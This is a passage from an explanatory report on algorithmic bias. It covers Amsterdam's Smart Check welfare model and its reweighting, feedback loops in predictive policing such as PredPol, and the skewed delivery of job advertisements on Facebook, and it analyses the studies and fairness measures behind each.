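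The base rates may be misleading. They are close to the rate in the training data and far from 7%, so they probably do not describe ordinary applicants. They also depend on staff's judgements of who merited investigation. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from their judgement rather than from the applications.

### The city's choice of measure

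The city chose to equalise the percentage of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. It chose this measure because unjustified investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. For "punitive" systems, whose interventions can hurt people, the tree recommends the false positive share if the developer trusts the labels and cares about everyone in a group, whether or not they merited the intervention. If the developer doesn't trust the labels, it suggests a method based on causal reasoning about how a sensitive characteristic affects the decision. The handbook considers the labels in most datasets trustworthy,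 but Smart Check's labels were open to doubt.

The false positive share can also understate disparities when base rates differ. The false positive rate was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, but their false positive share was only 1.3 times as high, because a smaller proportion of them had applications that did not merit investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to 13.70%, the model would have met its standard, but 34% of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications (13.70/40.3) would still have been flagged for investigation, compared with 26% of Dutch ones.

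### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model in May 2022, on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

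The city tried to correct the bias by nationality but not the other biases. It used reweighting, which makes some records count more than others in training. The city increased the weight of Western applicants who had merited investigation and of non-Western applicants who had not. It reduced the weight of the remaining records.

The invented example below uses a common formula for the weights. Of 1,000 past cases, 51% were investigation worthy, with a rate of 45% for Western applicants and 60% for non-Western applicants. Each weight is the number of cases expected if both groups had the overall rate, divided by the actual number.

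| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 270 | 1.133 | 306 |
| Western, not investigation worthy | 330 | 0.891 | 294 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 240 | 0.850 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not investigation worthy | 160 | 1.225 | 196 |

After weighting, 51% of each group is investigation worthy. A feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps the model predict the label, so the model is less likely to use it. The developers need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, even though the model never receives it.

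In tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting balances the labels in the training data and does not directly control how many people the model wrongly flags, so the shares could still differ among later applicants.

The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened that gap as a side effect. One possible explanation is that the reweighted model relied less on features linked to nationality and more on others linked to parenthood. A city spokesperson said that the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

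Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could also hide bias against combinations of groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% each of Dutch men and non-Dutch women, but 10% each of Dutch women and non-Dutch men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for Dutch people, non-Dutch people, men and women, even though non-Dutch women are wrongly flagged twice as often as Dutch women.

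### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the 2023 pilot: June to August (Lighthouse Reports), April to July (the Algorithm Register), and April to August (Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform). The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. The table shows which groups the caseworkers and each version of the model wrongly flagged more often.

| | By nationality | By sex |
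|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' had been. Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether it discriminated. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare it with caseworkers over the same period.

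Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model. But he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

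The figures are somewhat uncertain. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and city officials ran them and returned the totals. The city could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

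### Why the bias changed

A threshold set too low is the best explanation for the extra investigations. It would increase false positives relative to false negatives, as happened in the pilot, and the unusual training data make such a mistake likely. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the threshold would easily have solved this problem, but that the new bias is harder to explain.

Under the city's measure, however, the threshold could also have contributed to the new bias. If a model flags everyone, its false positive share equals the share of people who do not merit investigation. With the base rates calculated above, that would be 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. Lowering the threshold far enough would therefore make the model look biased against Dutch people, even if nobody's score changed. The effect would be small if few pilot applicants merited investigation.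 For example, base rates of 7% and 9% would give shares of 93% and 91%. The false positive rate is a useful check because it is 100% for both groups when everyone is flagged. If the pilot's false positive rate was also clearly higher for Dutch applicants, this effect cannot be the whole explanation.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate were 22% higher for women, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would mean 195 women and 160 men, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about one time in 30. The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups, which fits the city's finding that its bias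 analysis was inconclusive.

Another possibility is that the pilot applicants differed from the people in the tests. Lighthouse Reports describes the test cases as recent applications. But the 30% difference the city found in that test matches the ratio of the published shares, 17.68% to 13.70%. If those figures come from the test, about half of the people in it merited investigation. The pilot would then have been the model's first use on ordinary applicants, and a correction that balanced errors in the earlier group might not have done so in the pilot.

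The labels could also have produced an apparent change. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 60 in each group merit investigation by the same standard. Investigators who are stricter with non-Dutch applicants might confirm 65 of the non-Dutch flags and 55 of the Dutch ones. The records would then contain 35 false positives among non-Dutch applicants and 45 among Dutch applicants, even though the model was equally accurate for both groups. The pilot's bias was in the same direction as the caseworkers' for both sex and nationality. That would be unsurprising if the staff who judged the flags applied the same uneven standard throughout, but two matches could easily be a coincidence.

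The disparity appeared once people used the model, but this is not enough to attribute it to social complexity, because a model can make different errors on new applicants even if no one responds to it. The published results contain no evidence that staff or applicants behaved differently because of Smart Check.

Running the first model and the reweighted one on the same pilot applications would narrow down the possible causes. If both wrongly flagged more Dutch people, reweighting would be an unlikely cause. If only the reweighted model did, the city had probably overcorrected. The comparison would still depend on the investigators' labels, which are least reliable for applications that no one examined closely. Several investigators could test the labels directly by judging the same applications without seeing names or nationalities.

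### Must reducing one bias increase another?

The impossibility theorem does not guarantee that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another when base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports says that it "will always" do so, presents this as a mathematical guarantee, and compares fairness testing to a game of whack-a-mole.

For a counterexample with the base rates of 47% and 60%, suppose a better model flags 70% of the people in each group who merit investigation. Among those who do not, it flags 20% of Dutch applicants and 25% of non-Dutch applicants.

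| | First model, Dutch | First model, non-Dutch | Better model, Dutch | Better model, non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 51.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The difference between the groups is smaller on every measure. Such a model is mathematically possible, although the city may not have been able to build one with the data and methods it had.

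In Amsterdam, reweighting reduced the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially increased the gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong. This was likely because the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants at a higher rate, while a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. Flagging only the most suspicious non-Dutch applicants reduces wrongful flags among them, but it also makes the remaining flags more reliable. Flagging more Dutch applicants adds weaker cases, which makes those flags less reliable. Both changes widen the gap in false discovery rates. A developer who only shifts flags from one group to another will often face this trade-off, but one who finds more informative features may not.

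Lighthouse Reports also calls the trade-off between groups unavoidable, citing the example of parents, but the evidence for this is weaker. No theorem implies that helping non-Western applicants must harm parents, and the city had neither measured the effect on parents nor tried to correct both biases together.

### The caseworkers' own biases

Before the pilot, the city also tested its existing process for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities. The city returned to this process when it ended the project.

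Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, who represented welfare recipients on a city advisory council, agreed that the existing system was discriminatory and said her group had always argued this, but she did not think it justified adding an algorithm.

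The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists existing safeguards: a second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the department does not ask about or record applicants' religion or origin. However, not recording origin makes it harder to check those decisions for bias.

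Human bias can disadvantage different groups in different places. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports an internal analysis which found that the fraud unit of UWV, a national benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. Amsterdam's caseworkers made more false accusations against Dutch nationals, at least by the city's labels. A welfare office therefore cannot rely on another agency's results to learn whom its own staff treat unfairly.

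### Whether to use such a system at all

The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check since city staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that it violated citizens' fundamental rights. About 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk, and the developers removed age and some other variables in response. De Koning thought the council would never have accepted the project because its members feared another scandal.

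The council's objection that the model was disproportionate would apply even if the model were perfectly fair, because it would still process every applicant's data to find a small minority to investigate. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application and that better screening would mean fewer needless investigations, but the pilot did not reduce them.

De Zwart accepted that the city had used every recommended tool, including bias tests and a human rights assessment, but still considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that judging people by data on their past behaviour was legitimate. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that officials had told councillors about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work. She thought questions such as when profiling is justified were political and could not be settled with a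 checklist.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025), Gerwin van Schie, Laura Candidatu and Diletta Huyskes trace the problem to older ideas about who deserves welfare. They argue that Rotterdam could have identified its model's biases in advance by examining the input categories and their history. Language skills and family relationships were obvious warning signs in Rotterdam's model. The same approach would have been less useful for predicting the errors of Smart Check, whose designers had removed the most obvious proxies and whose bias changed direction between versions. But it could have led Amsterdam to ask about parents, whom the city's own analysis overlooked.

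Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and says agencies should stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that such systems should be possible in some cases, but that preventing fraud might be a better use of money. Bodaar now says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

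De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, already uses an algorithm to help people. It identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them personal guidance. More than 1,800 parents had accepted this help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency has still not registered the algorithm, despite serious defects that the national audit office identified in 2025. The auditors were concerned that staff looking for benefit abuse could read the notes from parents' conversations with their advisers.

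## Predictive policing and data that the system produces itself

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on cases that its own staff had chosen to investigate, but it ended the project before the model's flags could become training data for a later version. Predictive policing software can learn from the results of its own predictions every day. The software predicts where crime will occur, commanders send patrols there, and the patrols record offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. The new records raise the predicted crime level for the same place, and commanders send more patrols. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

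The best-known product of this kind is PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. It divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and shows officers the ones with the highest predicted crime for their shift. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues give its published formula in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017):

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in a square on day t, and μ is the square's long-term rate. Each past incident on a day tᵢ adds an amount that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω, as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.03 to the predicted rate at first and half that a week later. The formula does not account for how much time the police spent in the square.

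That omission matters mostly for incidents that officers come across on patrol, which Ensign and colleagues call discovered incidents. It matters less for crimes such as car theft, which residents can report regardless of where officers patrol.

### Two districts and an urn

Suppose one officer visits one of two districts each day, with a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance on a visit to district B. Ensign and colleagues represent the police records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. Patrolling in proportion to crime would mean spending 11/21, or 52.4%, of days in B.

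If *b* is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b))

| B's share of the balls now | Chance that the next new ball is B's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

The chance that the next record comes from B is always higher than B's current share of the records, so that share tends to keep rising. When visits are split evenly, new records arrive in proportion to the two areas' crime rates. But once B gets more visits, it produces more records because of those visits as well as its higher crime rate. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the visits, with probability 1.

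With rates this close, B's share would take about 37 years to reach 60%, starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance. Early luck matters more than the difference in rates. Even if the two districts had identical crime rates, the split would settle at a random value, with a 95% chance of falling between 29% and 71%.

Patrol allocations drift towards one district faster when software discards old records, as PredPol does, because recent patrols then account for more of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted every day. They used estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the allocation moved towards sending every patrol there.

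Residents' reports limit the effect. If reports reflect crime accurately and count as much as discovered incidents, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, the same calculation gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. However, in simulations by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol's own algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

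The correction discards some discovered incidents. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new ball only if the second is the other colour. The more often the police visit a district, the smaller the share of its discovered incidents that enters the data. The table shows 1,000 days on which B gets 90% of the visits.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 100 | 900 |
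| Crimes found | 10 | 99 |
| Share of records kept | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The kept records are in the ratio 10 to 11, which matches the crime rates despite the lopsided patrols. A police department could filter its data this way without access to the software's code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions still fluctuated, but around the right values.

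The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in B, the filtered data will still include too many discovered incidents from B.

### Oakland's drug records

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

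Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar across these groups. The simulated patrols added no records, so this result involves no feedback. The algorithm reproduced a disparity that was already in its data.

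In a second simulation, designed to study feedback, police observed 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the predicted rate elsewhere. The 20% increase was assumed, not measured from real patrols.

PredPol objected that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included drug incidents without an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. People do not always use drugs at home, but about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which she considered reasonably likely to occur near home. She also pointed out that the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug users. It requires patrols to add records, which is much more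 plausible for drug possession than for burglary.

### Why victims' reports can mislead too

Police learn of burglaries and robberies mainly from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. Relying on public reports weakens the feedback loop but introduces another source of error, because some victims are less likely than others to call the police.

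Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime in half a year, and 13% of those victims reported it. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims, and 28% of them reported it. If each victim suffered one crime, the police would receive about 23 reports per 1,000 residents in Usaquén and 36 in Kennedy, although Usaquén had more crime per resident.

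Akpinar and colleagues trained a model similar to PredPol on about four years of simulated crime reports and had it select 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometre square. On average, it predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy. A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, predicted numbers close to the true ones.

Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate helped only partly. Suppose two squares in a district each had ten crimes, and residents reported three from one and one from the other. The district's reporting rate is 20%, so the correction gives 15 and 5. The district total is right, but the police still favor the first square even though both had the same number of crimes. Fixing this would require a separate survey for every small area. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*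 (2026) proposes looking for areas whose reporting pattern differs from that of similar areas, but this does not estimate how much crime goes unreported.

The Bogotá simulation did not let patrols influence later reports, so its errors come from measurement rather than feedback. These errors may not affect the groups that critics expect. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Where victims rarely call the police, the likely harm is too little protection. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both PredPol and ordinary hot-spot policing. In some cases, the bias was towards over-policing White neighbourhoods. That study treated recorded crimes as all crimes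 and applied the same reporting rate everywhere, so it could not capture the measurement problem found in Bogotá.

### The Los Angeles experiment

The main evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in each division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time during their shifts. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

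*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests. The table combines the paper's figures for the three divisions, adjusted because one division had fewer algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black people arrested inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people arrested inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
| White people arrested inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |
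| All arrests of these groups in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |

The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm selected places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were lower in one division and not significantly different in the others.

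These results are good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not greatly change whom the police arrested across the divisions. The evidence from inside the boxes is weaker because it rests on few arrests. The Black share of those arrests rose from 49% to 56%. In a rough calculation from the published counts, adjusted for differences between divisions, the odds that an arrested person was Black were 1.4 times as high under the algorithm. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

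The experiment compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same biases, so it cannot show that either method was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest. The design was also not suited to detecting feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random and added to the same crime records. Any loop that built up over months would have affected both.

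The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) points out that Brantingham and Mohler also had a stake in the outcome because they founded PredPol.

### Feedback in a deployed system

The news organisation The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million predictions made by the PredPol software and reported persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted and those it did not (*The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software*, 2021). The Markup could not determine whether officers had followed the predictions or made arrests because of them (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021), so its analysis cannot show whether a feedback loop caused the differences.

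*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer. In November 2019, a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. The software kept generating the old boxes but no longer showed them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare similar places with and without an instruction to patrol. The table gives the estimated effect of that instruction per 1,000 boxes in a shift.

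| | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect | Did the model use these records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | Mostly |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 (marginally significant) | No |

Calls about gunshots increased, which would raise later predictions for the same boxes. But serious crime fell, apparently because the patrols deterred it, and this would lower later predictions and send officers elsewhere. Lum and Isaac's simulation included only feedback that raises predictions. Traffic incidents probably increased because officers in the area stopped more drivers, but PredPol did not use those records, so they could not affect later predictions.

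Arrests of White people for serious violence fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). Arrests in traffic incidents also rose disproportionately for Black people.

Jabri's working paper studies a system in use and measures half of the loop, namely how the instruction to patrol changed the records. It does not test whether those records led later predictions to concentrate patrols further, and the jurisdiction had no data on where officers actually went. The runaway allocation in the urn model therefore remains a result from theory and simulation.

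### Systems in use and withdrawn

Many US police departments have given up stand-alone prediction software. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 review by the think tank R Street Institute, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after its inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. In 2019, Chicago had ended its list of people at risk of involvement in violence. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, agreed in 2024 to end a programme that sent deputies repeatedly to the homes of predicted offenders.

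SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, took over Geolitica's clients and includes crime prediction in a larger set of police tools. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flag vehicles for officers to stop. A model trained on the results of such stops could have the urn's problem, because there is no record of what a search would have found when a driver wasn't stopped.

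Amnesty International UK's *UK police forces supercharging racism crime predicting tech* reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK police forces had used prediction or profiling systems, 32 of them to predict crime by location. The count includes past use, so the number of forces still using them may be lower. Amnesty has called for a ban. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026), UK police are also developing AI tools with the software company Palantir, to analyse seized phones and other sensitive data rather than to choose where to patrol.

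## Job advertisements shown to fewer women without anyone asking for it

An online job advertisement can reach fewer women than men even if every record behind it is accurate, because advertising space is auctioned and other companies may bid more to reach women. Women who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply, so the disparity arises before any employer or screening software reviews an application.

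### From an advertiser's budget to a person's screen

On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, such as all adults in one country, and an objective, such as clicks. It also sets a budget or a maximum price, and the platform bids on its behalf. Each time a page has room for an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers whose audience includes the person looking at it. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook:

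Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the advertisement's text and images.

A disparity can come from the targeting, if the advertiser excludes women or picks an audience with few of them. It can also come from the bids. In the invented example below, a careers website bids 20 cents per click for everyone, while a shop bids more for women because women who click buy more from it than men who click. The example omits quality scores because they are equal.

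| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on the careers advertisement | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Value of the careers site's bid | 20 × 1.0% = 0.20 cents | 20 × 1.2% = 0.24 cents |
| Chance of clicking on the shop's advertisement | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Value of the shop's bid | 18 × 1.0% = 0.18 cents | 30 × 1.0% = 0.30 cents |
| Winner | Careers site | Shop |

The careers site loses the auction for the woman even though she is more likely than the man to click on its advertisement. It would have to bid more than 25 cents to win. If the shop takes part in 22% of auctions and the careers site wins all the others, the careers advertisement reaches 780 of every 1,000 women and all of the men.

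The platform's predictions can also cause a job advertisement to be shown to fewer women, even when reaching women costs no more than reaching men. Suppose the platform predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.6% of women will click on an advertisement for a mechanic's job. A bid of 20 cents per click is then worth 0.24 cents for a man and 0.12 cents for a woman. If a rival advertiser's bid is worth 0.18 cents for everybody, the man sees the job advertisement and the woman sees the rival's.

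### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website that gives information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries and targeted men and women aged 18 and over. They first set a maximum bid of 20 cents per click, then raised it in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement.

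Men saw the advertisement 2.53 million times, 28% more than the 1.98 million times women saw it. The gap was widest between the ages of 35 and 44, at 45%. The advertisement was meant to inform adults of both sexes, so its purpose gives no reason to show it to fewer women.

Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, on 0.167% of views compared with 0.131%, so it is unlikely that the algorithm showed it to fewer women because it had learned they were less interested. There were also plenty of women to show it to, since they made up 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide.

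Lambrecht and Tucker then considered whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice. They compared countries using World Bank data on women's employment, girls' schooling and legal equality, and found no significant relationship between these measures and the gap. This test is weaker than the one on clicks because the equality index covered only 42 of the countries, and the analysis put countries that had no data in the same group as those that scored low.

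The evidence better supported an explanation based on competing bids. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Records from a separate online retailer suggested a reason for the difference. Women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely to buy something than men who did.

The careers site paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, which seems to contradict this explanation. But Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the site had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so the prices it paid leave out the auctions it lost because ads shown to women cost more than that maximum. Women also clicked more often, so an equal price per click means each view by a woman cost roughly a quarter more.

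Similar campaigns in the United States on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram also reached more men. On Instagram, women received about 15% of views, but men clicked more often there, so predictions of who would click may have widened the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the algorithm or the rival bids, and they call their evidence on bidding "suggestive rather than conclusive".

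### Changing the budget, then the picture

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the role of price more directly by running identical Facebook advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets. Because only the budget changed, differences in content or targeting cannot explain the shift. The result also supports an explanation from social complexity, because the disparity changed with an advertiser's position in the market while the delivery system stayed the same.

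They then kept the budget and target audience fixed and varied the content. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the images in the advertisements.

This could have happened because men and women reacted differently to the pictures, or because Facebook's software had classified the pictures in advance. To find out which, Ali and colleagues made photographs 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data were still in the file. When the advertisements targeted all US adults, those with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so the software must have caused the difference.

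Real job advertisements produced large differences too. Ali and colleagues targeted the same people with advertisements for eleven occupations, at the same time and with the same budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Every advertisement faced the same competitors, so rival bids alone cannot explain the differences. Facebook could still reply that its system had found the people best qualified for each job.

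### Jobs with the same qualifications

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to address that reply in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but were at companies, or in industries, with different shares of women.

| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
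| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers) |

Both advertisements in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of viewers for both. On Facebook, women's share was significantly higher for the employer in the right-hand column in all nine trials, three for each pair. On LinkedIn, the difference was not significant in eight of nine trials and barely significant in the ninth.

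The advertiser's objective accounted for part of the skew on Facebook. Imana and colleagues first asked Facebook to optimize for "conversions", which meant looking for people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but was still significant in at least two of the three trials for each job.

The study's design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but not differences in job preferences. Women may be more willing to deliver groceries than pizza, and Facebook may have learned this from their behaviour. US law lets employers prefer people who meet a genuine requirement of the job, but a greater tendency to click on an advertisement is not such a requirement. The LinkedIn results suggest that a large platform can deliver job advertisements without this skew. However, LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex,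 so the researchers had to infer it from the viewers' county. LinkedIn also withheld the county for between 31% and 44% of views in the runs they tabulated.

### The 2022 settlement with Meta

In 2022 Meta settled allegations by the US Justice Department that its system delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. It agreed to build a "variance reduction system", which compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. For sex, the measure is:

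Variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

A group's eligible share is its share of all advertising views by people in the target audience over the previous 30 days. Its actual share is its share of views of this advertisement. If women's eligible share is 50% but their actual share is 60%, the variance is 10 percentage points.

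Meta must keep the variance by sex to no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, and to no more than 5% for 84.5% of them. The targets for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, are 81% and 61%. Men received 56% of the views of Lambrecht and Tucker's advertisement. If women had accounted for half of the eligible views, its variance would have been 6%, which is within the 10% limit but above the 5% limit.

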